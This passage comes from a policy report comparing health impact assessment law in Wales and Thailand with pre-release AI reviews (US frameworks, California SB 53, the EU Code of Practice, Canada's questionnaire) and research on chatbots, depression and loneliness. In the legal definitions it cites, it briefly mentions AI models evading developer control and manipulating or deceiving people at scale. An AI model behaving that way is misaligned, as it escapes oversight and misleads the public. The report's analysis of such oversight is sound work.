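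The regulations also don't require independent review, and bodies judge the quality of their own HIAs. Public Health Wales' *Health Impact Assessment (HIA) regulations* explains that the agency will offer training and advice but can't approve an HIA or contribute to one on another body's behalf.

The Public Health (Wales) Act 2017 requires a body to take its HIA into account, but the regulations don't require the body to follow the recommendations or explain why it rejected them.

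People had warned the government about several of these gaps. The Welsh Government's *Consultation on Health Impact Assessment (Wales) Regulations* (2025) summarises 63 responses. Nine respondents wanted a way to show how bodies had dealt with an HIA's recommendations, and eight wanted a central organisation to publish HIAs and rate their quality. Three worried that an HIA might be published only after the change had taken effect. The final text still allows this, because it sets no deadline linked to the decision. The government wanted bodies to be able to publish several assessments together.

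Even the timing of the assessment causes some confusion. A September 2026 presentation by Green and colleagues lists retrospective health impact assessments among those possible under the regulations. That is hard to reconcile with a duty that applies when a body "proposes" to decide, or with the duty to take the findings into account.

Enforcement depends on judicial review, in which someone with a sufficient interest asks a court to decide whether a public body acted lawfully. This is a real threat to a body that does no HIA, but probably a weaker one to a body that does a shallow HIA, because judges usually examine whether officials followed the law rather than whether their analysis was good.

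The official cost estimate suggests that the government doesn't expect much work. It puts a standard HIA at about £5,000, including staff time, venue hire, design and translation. It assumes that 54 of the bodies will each make one strategic decision a year on average. They now do about ten HIAs a year between them, so this would mean 44 more, at a cost of £220,000. With training, evaluation and the government's own HIAs, the total extra cost is £397,600 in 2027–28 and £410,100 in 2028–29.

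One strategic decision a year seems low, given the examples in the guidance. A health board could easily adopt a financial strategy, reorganise a service and award a large contract in the same year. If the 54 bodies averaged three a year, they would need 152 extra HIAs, costing £760,000. Either the duty will cost more than expected, or bodies will interpret "strategic" narrowly or spend less on each HIA.

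The government has set aside £90,000 over three years for an independent evaluation of whether the rules are clear, consistent and not too burdensome, and whether they have achieved their aims, including better health. It expects the work to begin before April 2027, which should give the evaluators a baseline for comparing later decisions.

### Map Ta Phut

Thailand has tried a much stronger law. Its 2007 constitution banned projects that might seriously harm a community's environment or health unless three conditions were met: a study of the effects on both, a public hearing, and an opinion from an independent body. It also gave communities the right to sue the government to enforce this. But officials kept issuing permits before they had set up the full procedure.

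People living near Map Ta Phut, a huge industrial estate on the coast south-east of Bangkok, had complained about pollution for years. In 2009 residents and an environmental group sued the agencies that had approved new projects there. On 29 September the Central Administrative Court suspended 76 projects. In December the Supreme Administrative Court allowed 11 of them to continue and kept the other 65 suspended.

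Billions of dollars of investment depended on the assessment, so companies and ministers could no longer treat it as a formality. The government wrote rules for HIAs and set up the independent body.

The victory was limited. In 2010 the government listed 11 types of project that it considered seriously harmful, although an advisory panel had recommended 18. In September the Central Administrative Court cancelled the permits of only two projects, and most of the others could go ahead. The litigation forced the government to create a procedure, but ministers then decided how many projects would have to follow it. Public bodies in Wales will have similar power to decide what counts as "strategic".

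### Does a legal duty cure box-ticking or cause it?

The best argument for a legal duty is that encouragement hasn't achieved much. Wales has had a specialist unit to promote HIA for more than 20 years, yet the number of HIAs has changed little since 2017. Voluntary HIAs also tend to reach decision-makers who already care about health. A legal duty could reach the others, and Blank and colleagues think it may be needed before anyone can gather good evidence.

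Supporters say a duty need not create a lot of paperwork. In an article for the Bevan Foundation, a Welsh think tank, the doctors' association BMA Cymru Wales argued that an initial screening would reserve detailed assessments for the proposals that need them. The Welsh Government goes further, saying that making HIA standard practice will reduce the risk of a "tick-box" exercise.

The argument against a universal duty is that it gives the work to people who have neither the skills nor any interest in the result. In the Welsh consultation, 14 respondents worried about a lack of capacity and expertise, and 14 about duplicating other assessments. RCP Cymru, which represents physicians in Wales, saw potential in combining assessments but warned that they must not become tick-box exercises. Fear of legal challenge could also make reports longer and more defensive without making them more useful.

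People who choose to do an HIA usually want to know what it finds. Green and colleagues describe how the voluntary HIA of lung cancer screening in Wales led to five focus groups and informed a survey with 2,476 responses. They say it also helped shape the programme. They work for the unit that promotes HIA, so their account isn't independent, but the follow-up work is a concrete result.

In Chinese cities, the requirement for HIA has spread faster than the means to enforce it. A 2019 national law required governments to establish HIA systems, and a pilot programme began in 2021. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and optimization of municipal-level health impact assessment policies in China*, checked 30 city policies for 39 features. All 30 set out clear objectives, responsibilities and procedures, but only 15 provided for supervision and performance assessment, and none included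 legal safeguards.

The city of Shaoxing planned to have about ten "outstanding cases" by the end of 2023 and about 20 by the end of 2024. Publicising good examples may encourage other departments, but a quota can encourage officials to choose easy proposals and write impressive reports.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the cities' policies have effectively protected public health, but their method can't show this. They examined policy documents rather than completed HIAs, and gave a policy credit for each feature it contained, whether or not anyone put that feature into practice. They acknowledge that they didn't measure real effects, so their study is better evidence of what the policies lack than of what they have achieved.

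None of these cases compares similar places with and without a legal duty, so they can't settle the dispute. The Commission's experience does count against the Welsh Government's claim that standard practice is enough, because impact assessment was standard practice there when Ståhl found health largely missing from its comparisons of options. Map Ta Phut counts against the view that a legal duty produces only paperwork. The important difference seems to be that the Thai projects couldn't lawfully proceed without the assessment, and people outside the government could enforce this.

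But strong enforcement can also work against health. Enforcement that lets residents stop a chemical plant because nobody assessed its effects on them may also let a tobacco company delay a smoking ban because officials underestimated its costs. So it matters a great deal who has to do the assessment. Requiring AI developers to assess their releases would put the burden on those who create the risk, while requiring governments to assess every new AI safety rule would give developers another way to resist regulation.

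## What do reviews of AI systems examine before release?

Before release, developers and governments examine frontier models mainly for their potential to contribute to a few kinds of disaster, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers. Preventing such disasters protects health, but the reviews rarely cover harm that reaches many people a little at a time, such as when users put off seeing a doctor or gradually stop seeing their friends. The European rules come closest to covering this kind of harm. Algorithmic impact assessments, which governments and researchers designed for particular uses of AI, are more like HIA, but few of them apply to a general-purpose model.

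### The federal order in the United States

Federal review is based on the White House executive order of 2 June 2026, which gave agencies 60 days to design a classified process and a voluntary framework. The classified process sets the cyber threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. The voluntary framework lets a developer find out whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

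The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners, and the public release may come later. Because 30 days is a maximum, two days of access would also meet the order's terms. If testers found something alarming, they could warn the developer and try to persuade it to wait, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. It also creates no right that members of the public could enforce in court, whereas residents near Map Ta Phut enforced one under the Thai constitution.

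The order barely mentions health. The departments it names deal with finance, defence, homeland security and commerce. Its only reference to health care is to rural hospitals, which it lists among the critical infrastructure operators that should get better cyber tools. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital can harm patients, but testing an AI system's hacking skill does not measure how many people would miss treatment.

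The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a policy research organisation, objects that the cybersecurity order leaves out algorithmic decisions about lending, hiring and health care, where there is evidence of worse outcomes for some racial groups. The objection applies more to the whole federal approach than to this order, since a cybersecurity order could hardly cover everything. An HIA team would recognise these subjects as determinants of health.

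The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as voluntary cybersecurity assessments that measure what a model could do in an attack. The White House then showed the framework to selected technology companies but didn't publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of these conversations. In a letter dated 9 September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026; Stan, 2026). They think secrecy favours the largest companies, which know the rules while their competitors have to guess.

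There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. The order required the benchmarking process to be classified, but not the rest of the framework, such as who takes part and what happens after a bad result. Outsiders can point out omissions in the framework only if they can see it, as with the scope of an HIA.

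Governments have also disagreed about who should see new models first. US officials asked developers not to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, before sharing them with the United States. They soon withdrew the request.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

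1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

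The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

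The auditors will be in place up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. That may be useful if the companies let them influence the standards. But the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of the listed commitments requires a company to wait for their findings before releasing a model. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still release a new model before its auditor had reported anything.

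The fourth layer, a board committee, is better than what many HIAs have. An HIA team often sends its recommendations to officials who can ignore them, whereas a board committee has authority over the company and would have a stated duty to see problems fixed. If companies ever assessed health effects, it would be sensible to send the results to this committee.

However, the auditors' task is narrow. They will assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A companion feature can work as intended and still leave its users lonelier, and the audit would find nothing wrong. An HIA team would examine the feature's effects on its users.

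The accord also creates no legal duties, although it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The public is worried but has no part in the arrangement. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing and cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

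### California's law

California has a binding law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, usually called SB 53. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies have to:

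- publish, and follow, a framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors, and review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model;
- publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, with its intended uses, any restrictions, and summaries of what their assessments of catastrophic risk found and how far outsiders took part;
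- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company;
- report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These duties depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

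Suppose 200 million people use a chatbot, and a new version gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance per year of serious injury because it gives worse medical advice. About 200 people a year would be seriously hurt, four times the legal threshold. But they would be hurt in about 200 separate incidents, and bad advice isn't on the list of things the model must have done. The developer wouldn't have to assess this risk under SB 53 or report the injuries. (The figures are invented, but any product with hundreds of millions of users could do this kind of harm.)

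The definition of an incident also excludes most everyday harm. A death counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, from a loss of control over a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights. A death after a long conversation with a chatbot that behaved normally would not usually count. A separate California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but this is a safeguard for a product in use and doesn't require anyone to estimate health effects before launch.

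A developer must publish a transparency report for a new or substantially modified *model*. It might not have to publish anything if it lowered the minimum age for its chatbot or added a companion mode to a model it had already released. HIA looks best suited to these release decisions.

An HIA could usefully borrow a rule from SB 53, which excludes the risk from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This is stricter than an ordinary estimate of marginal effect, which would count what users could get from rivals. The stricter rule makes sense because, if ten companies each compared their product with the other nine, each might find that its own adds almost nothing, however much harm the ten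 products do together.

### Does disclosure achieve anything?

SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" when demonstrated capability and verified compliance are needed. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and banned some deployments, but the governor vetoed it.

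The criticism is slightly too harsh. A large developer can violate the law by failing to comply with the framework it publishes or by making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. But the developer writes the framework itself, so a vague one carries less legal risk for it than a precise one. The penalties are also small. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and far less for the biggest ones.

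*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, gives the best defence of the law. Scott Singer, the lead writer, and his co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. The report presents SB 53 as a way to produce that evidence. Developers know most about the technology, so under the law they design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies then verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Some contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but aren't all disinterested.

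They don't think the law is sufficient. In their view, California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They are right that details settled early, such as how much a framework has to contain, will affect what the state learns.

For population health, however, the main problem is the limited range of harms the state will collect evidence about. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents starting in January 2027, but even if every company reported perfectly, those summaries would contain almost no information about sleep, loneliness or missed diagnoses. The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of who and what counts as "frontier" every year, but not its definition of "catastrophic risk".

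### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Most large Western developers signed its chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused.

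Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour, for example by deceiving large numbers of them.

The fourth risk comes closest to everyday use, and American rules have no real equivalent. The Code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks. The first type they must consider is risks to public health, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health.

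The steps would be familiar to an HIA practitioner. The developer first identifies risks and writes scenarios of how they might happen. It then analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number, a position on a matrix or a description in words. Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it set in advance. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must either add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict or withhold the model. It reports the whole analysis to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising such models, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

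Requiring developers to set the criteria in advance is a strength of the Code. An HIA usually ends with recommendations, and officials then decide how much harm they will tolerate. A developer under the Code has to set that limit before it sees the results, which makes it harder to explain away a bad finding just before a launch. However, the developer still chooses the criteria, and most existing ones concern dangerous capabilities. It is far from obvious what level of added loneliness a company should call unacceptable.

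Suppose a developer wants to give its model permanent memory and a warmer personality, and some staff fear that isolated teenagers will come to depend on it. Dependence could plausibly harm public mental health, so the developer should consider it. But under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The developer could argue that dependence isn't a systemic risk because much weaker chatbots also make some users dependent. On one reading of the rules, the developer could lawfully exclude this risk even if the changes affected millions of people.

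A developer that kept the risk in scope could study it with methods the Code lists for gathering evidence, such as surveys, community consultations and other research on how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. But these are only examples, and a developer may rely on literature reviews and expert panels instead.

The Code is stronger than California's law once a model is in use. Signatories must monitor their models after release and report serious incidents, including the death of one person or serious harm to one person's physical or mental health. The first report is due within 10 days of the developer learning that its model was involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to health. In the invented example of 200 injuries, the developer would have to report every injury it knew of and could connect to the model. A slow rise in anxiety across the whole population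 would still go unnoticed, because no single case would look like an incident.

Enforcement is also stronger than in California. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act. It can also demand information and restrict or recall a model. But the reports to the AI Office mostly stay private, since developers only have to publish summaries where necessary to deal with systemic risks. Outsiders therefore can't easily find out whether any developer has yet treated an everyday health effect as systemic.

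### What developers publish about users' health

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, long documents that they usually publish with a new model. These cards have come to cover more about health. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 included scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which doctors wrote the marking criteria. That October, the company said its standard tests for later models would also cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, in addition to its existing tests for suicide and self-harm. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1.

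These tests are useful and cover the kind of harm that SB 53 omits. But they measure what a model writes, and health effects depend on what people do next. Someone may ignore good advice, misread it, or use it as a reason not to see a doctor. As with the redesigned park in the Scottish guidance, there may be strong evidence for one link in the pathway and little for the others. A test conversation also cannot show the effects of talking to a chatbot every evening for a year.

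The tests also can't measure effects on people who don't use the product, such as a teacher whose pupils stop doing their own work or an illustrator who loses customers. A system card understandably leaves these people out because it describes a model, but an HIA includes them as part of the population it covers.

### Assessments of particular uses

Algorithmic impact assessments, by contrast, usually start from a proposed use of an automated system, and the assessor considers whom it may affect. This makes them closer to HIA in method, although health is often only one of several subjects.

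Canada has the best-known example. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an online questionnaire before they use an automated system to make or support certain decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. Some questions cover how the decision will affect people's health and wellbeing, rights and economic interests, and whether the effects are reversible. Others cover safeguards, including whom the department has consulted.

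The level automatically determines which rules apply. At the two lower levels, the system may make the decision without a person's direct involvement, while at the two higher levels a human must make the final decision. Rules on matters such as outside review and staff training also become stricter as the level rises. Because these rules apply automatically, a department can't file the assessment and then ignore it, as often happens when assessments become box-ticking.

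But the people who want the system also fill in the form, as the council officers did in North Tyneside. If they earn at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the tool cuts the system's impact score by 15%. A system with a raw score of 55% would fall from the third level to the second and no longer need a human to make the final decision. The reduction may be fair if the safeguards are good, but it also gives officials a reason to rate them generously.

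Evidence on how well this has worked is limited. In 2024 a research team at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 federal uses of AI and automation, while the government had published only around 20 completed assessments. This suggests that the questionnaire reaches only a small part of the government's use of AI, though some of the other uses may not have needed a published assessment, because the duty leaves out many older systems and any tool that doesn't contribute to decisions about people. The published forms can show what officials expected, but not whether anyone was better off as a result.

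In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed a more ambitious assessment for the National Medical Imaging Platform. The platform was a planned collection of NHS scans that companies and researchers could use to develop AI. Applicants would write down the possible harms and benefits of their project, discuss them with patients and members of the public in a workshop, and then revise the assessment. A committee would use the revised assessment when deciding whether to give applicants the data, and the assessments would be public.

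Two features of this design address recurring problems in HIA. The public would take part before the decision, and the applicant would need something that only the committee could give. The committee would therefore have the kind of leverage that a government has over a mine that needs a permit. A company releasing a chatbot already has its data and doesn't need anyone's permission, so it would have much less reason to cooperate. The 2022 publication was a plan for a trial, so it doesn't show whether the workshops would change many projects.

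Carmel Williams's *A Health Rights Impact Assessment Guide for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2020) starts from the right to health. An assessor who uses it considers whether an AI project would make health care more or less available, whether it would discriminate, and whether the people affected have a say. The assessment would therefore detect some unfair effects that an average would hide. But Williams wrote the guide for health projects, such as a tool that helps a clinic diagnose disease. Most people's use of a general-purpose chatbot does not involve a clinic, even if it affects their health.

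Under the EU's AI Act, public bodies and private providers of public services will have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using most kinds of "high-risk" system. So will companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harm it may do to them, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the authority that supervises the market. The Act encourages them to involve the people affected but doesn't require it.

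This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to December 2027, eight months after Wales begins its compulsory HIAs. There is therefore no record yet of how organisations carry it out. The duty falls on the organisation that uses a system, so a developer releasing a chatbot to the public wouldn't have to assess anything under it. A hospital or a benefits office might later assess its own use of the same model. As with the Welsh AI plan, each assessment could find only a small effect, and nobody would assess the combined effect.

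### How the reviews compare with HIA

Public health specialists may underestimate the case for concentrating on catastrophes. Reviewers have little time before a release, so it makes sense to spend it on harm that they could not correct later, such as a pandemic, rather than on a chatbot's personality, which a developer can change after complaints. But developers can correct slower harm only if somebody notices it. If depression rose slightly across hundreds of millions of users, people might not connect the rise to a particular release.

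In the table, "present" means the rules require something close to the HIA step, "partial" means they require it only for some kinds of harm or leave it optional, and "missing" means they don't require it.

| HIA step | US order and accord | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Canada's questionnaire | EU fundamental rights assessment (from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Partial: hacking ability decides which models count | Partial: computing power and catastrophic risk | Partial: public health counts if the risk is systemic | Present: the score sets the level of scrutiny | Present: the Act lists the users and uses covered |
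| Indirect pathways | Missing | Missing | Partial: scenarios for systemic risks | Partial: health and economic effects, but not the links between them | Missing |
| Affected groups | Missing | Missing | Partial: research on vulnerable groups is optional | Partial: some questions on who is affected | Present |
| Quantification | Partial: cyber tests only | Partial: a threshold for deaths and damage, but no required estimate | Partial: likelihood and severity, in numbers or words | Partial: a risk score, not a health estimate | Missing |
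| Public participation | Missing | Missing before release; the public can report incidents | Partial: consultation is optional | Partial: the form records any consultation | Partial: consultation is optional |
| Recommendations | Partial: companies fix faults in their controls | Partial: safeguards against catastrophic risk | Partial: safeguards against systemic risk | Present: each level has required safeguards | Present: oversight, and a plan in case of harm |
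| Follow-up | Partial: monitoring of controls, with no date for audits to finish | Partial: reports of critical incidents | Present: monitoring, and reports of serious harm to one person | Present: departments monitor results and update the form | Partial: users update it when circumstances change |

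## What is known about how general-purpose AI affects population health?

Researchers know roughly who uses general-purpose AI and are beginning to learn how a few weeks of use affects people's moods and social lives. Hardly anyone has measured whether it makes a population healthier or sicker. The best evidence is on loneliness, where the effects found so far are small. There is much less evidence on jobs, which could matter more.

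### AI as a determinant of health

Public health researchers were already extending the list of determinants of health before chatbots became common. *A scoping review and expert consensus on digital determinants of health* (van Kessel, Seghers and colleagues, 2024) defines a digital determinant as any factor rooted in or inseparable from the digital world that can directly or indirectly influence health or wellbeing. Drawing on 204 publications, it lists 127 determinants that emerged or changed as society went digital. Only 37 are digital in themselves, such as internet access and cyberbullying. The rest are social, commercial or political conditions that technology has altered. The researchers and their collaborators rated 30 of the 127 as particularly urgent for policy.

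A scoping team could use this list as a checklist, but it doesn't estimate the size of any effect, and its last literature search was in September 2023, before most research on chatbots was published. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI also differs from the other items on the list because it produces new content, adapts to each user during a conversation, affects several other determinants at once, and changes whenever its developer updates it. These updates make research especially difficult, since a study that follows chatbot users for two years may cover four or five different models under one name.

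Their main proposal is to borrow a distinction from air pollution research. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure reaches people through institutions and media whether or not they use AI. Someone who has never used ChatGPT may still have an insurance claim decided with the help of an algorithm, or wait longer in an emergency department because software ranked other patients as more urgent.

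The distinction helps researchers avoid mistaking people who don't use AI for an unexposed comparison group. It also separates harms that users might avoid by changing their habits from those that only institutions or regulators can change. The line isn't always clear, as Parikh and colleagues accept, since a person who scrolls through health videos has chosen to watch them but hasn't chosen how software selects them. They also stress that, unlike air pollution, AI may do people good.

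Other determinants of health, such as income, can also act through AI. If richer people can afford better AI tools and get better health information from them, AI would widen an existing gap in health. Parikh and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, as they do much of their framework. The framework organises questions well, but it isn't evidence that AI has changed anyone's health.

### Who uses it, and are they more depressed?

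Parikh and colleagues illustrate personal exposure with a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 57% of adults said they used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, and 17% said they used AI for health, a category that includes symptom checkers and fitness apps as well as chatbots.

Among adults who hadn't finished high school, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree. Black adults were more likely to use AI for health (30%) than White (16%) or Hispanic (9%) adults. Parikh and colleagues suspect that worse health and the cost of ordinary care explain the higher figure for Black adults, but they can't test that with this survey. The racial groups were also small. The "other or multiracial" group, for example, had 112 people, so an estimate of 30% for that group could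 easily be off by eight or nine points.

Estimates of more specific uses vary widely. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* reports that 35% of an online panel of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 used AI at least weekly for mental health support. In a sample of 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census, about 12% used it at least weekly for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. The two groups differed in age and country and answered different questions, but the threefold gap still makes exposure hard to estimate.

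Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes. This is right if "representative" means a random sample, but *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) meets a looser definition. The researchers asked 20,847 adults in spring 2025 how often they used AI and how often they had symptoms of depression. The participants had volunteered for a commercial panel, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the national population.

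About 10% of participants used AI every day. Of these, 32% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income, education and similar factors, daily users still had 29% higher odds of such symptoms. The average difference between daily users and people who never used AI was small, about one point on a 27-point scale.

Perlis and colleagues say their results fit equally well with AI use causing depression, depression leading people to use AI, or neither. Two findings make the first explanation less convincing. People who used AI several times a day had no more symptoms than those who used it once a day, whereas a harmful exposure usually does more damage at higher doses. Only personal use was associated with worse symptoms, as one would expect if unhappy people were turning to chatbots for comfort.

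*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations of 766 people who had also completed a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms talked to ChatGPT more about mental health, loneliness and relationships, often late at night. Such habits could produce a correlation like the one in the survey even if the chatbot did no harm. They could also hide a benefit if some of these people would have felt worse without the chatbot.

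The total amount of use may be the wrong thing to measure. *Beyond Frequency* found no association between how often Chinese university students used AI and their depressive symptoms. Students who used it to search for information or translate had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for companionship or help with writing had slightly more.

### Loneliness and companionship

Experiments can avoid the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 adults agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers, four of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

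On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show that the chatbot caused either change. The holidays or the weather might have had the same effect. People who talked to it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is the study's best-known result, but participants chose how long to talk, so, like a survey, it can't establish that longer use caused these outcomes. The voice and the topic were assigned at random, and they made very little difference to loneliness.

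A smaller trial, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did include people without a chatbot. In it, 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of that size could miss a small effect, though probably not a large one.

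Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a product decision in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very eager to form a relationship. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

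The friendlier versions made people more attached. Participants reported more sadness when conversations ended (by about six points on a 100-point scale) and a stronger wish for future AI companionship. But the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or on social health (loneliness and social connection). People assigned to discuss emotional topics finished the month in marginally worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics.

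Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependency. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. It isn't a medical diagnosis, and nobody knows how often it leads to one. Attachment also peaked at moderate friendliness, near the level Kirk and colleagues measured in typical models released in 2025. Because these differences can be measured between versions of the same model, a developer deciding how warm to make a new voice could run a similar trial before launch.

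In the most informative recent trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used AI mainly for practical tasks. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for one day, by a tenth of a standard deviation. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the one-day group about 53% of the time.

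They also met more people in person. Some described asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas when they would normally have asked the chatbot. This suggests that a purely practical tool can remove small reasons to talk to other people, a pathway that a review of companion apps alone would miss. Mood, wider wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks later, when participants were free to use AI again.

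One reason for caution is that participants knew which group they were in. All had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study may have missed people who depend on it heavily. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). The effect was larger for people who had held accounts for longer, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. When one person gives up AI, their friends may have time to talk, but the result might be different if a whole town gave it up or if the friends had also got used to asking chatbots.

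The researchers blocked 36 AI services because participants would otherwise have switched from one to another. This means they estimated the effect of having access to AI assistants at all. Releasing one more model into a market full of similar ones would probably have a much smaller effect.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so lonely people may instead have been more likely to keep using the chatbots. The associations were also very small,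 and nearly two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the follow-up.

It is also unclear whether loneliness related to AI use makes people ill. Fang and colleagues cite research linking chronic loneliness to a nearly 30% higher risk of death, but a slight change over two weeks is not chronic loneliness. No study has followed chatbot users long enough to show whether such loneliness harms their health.

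### People in crisis

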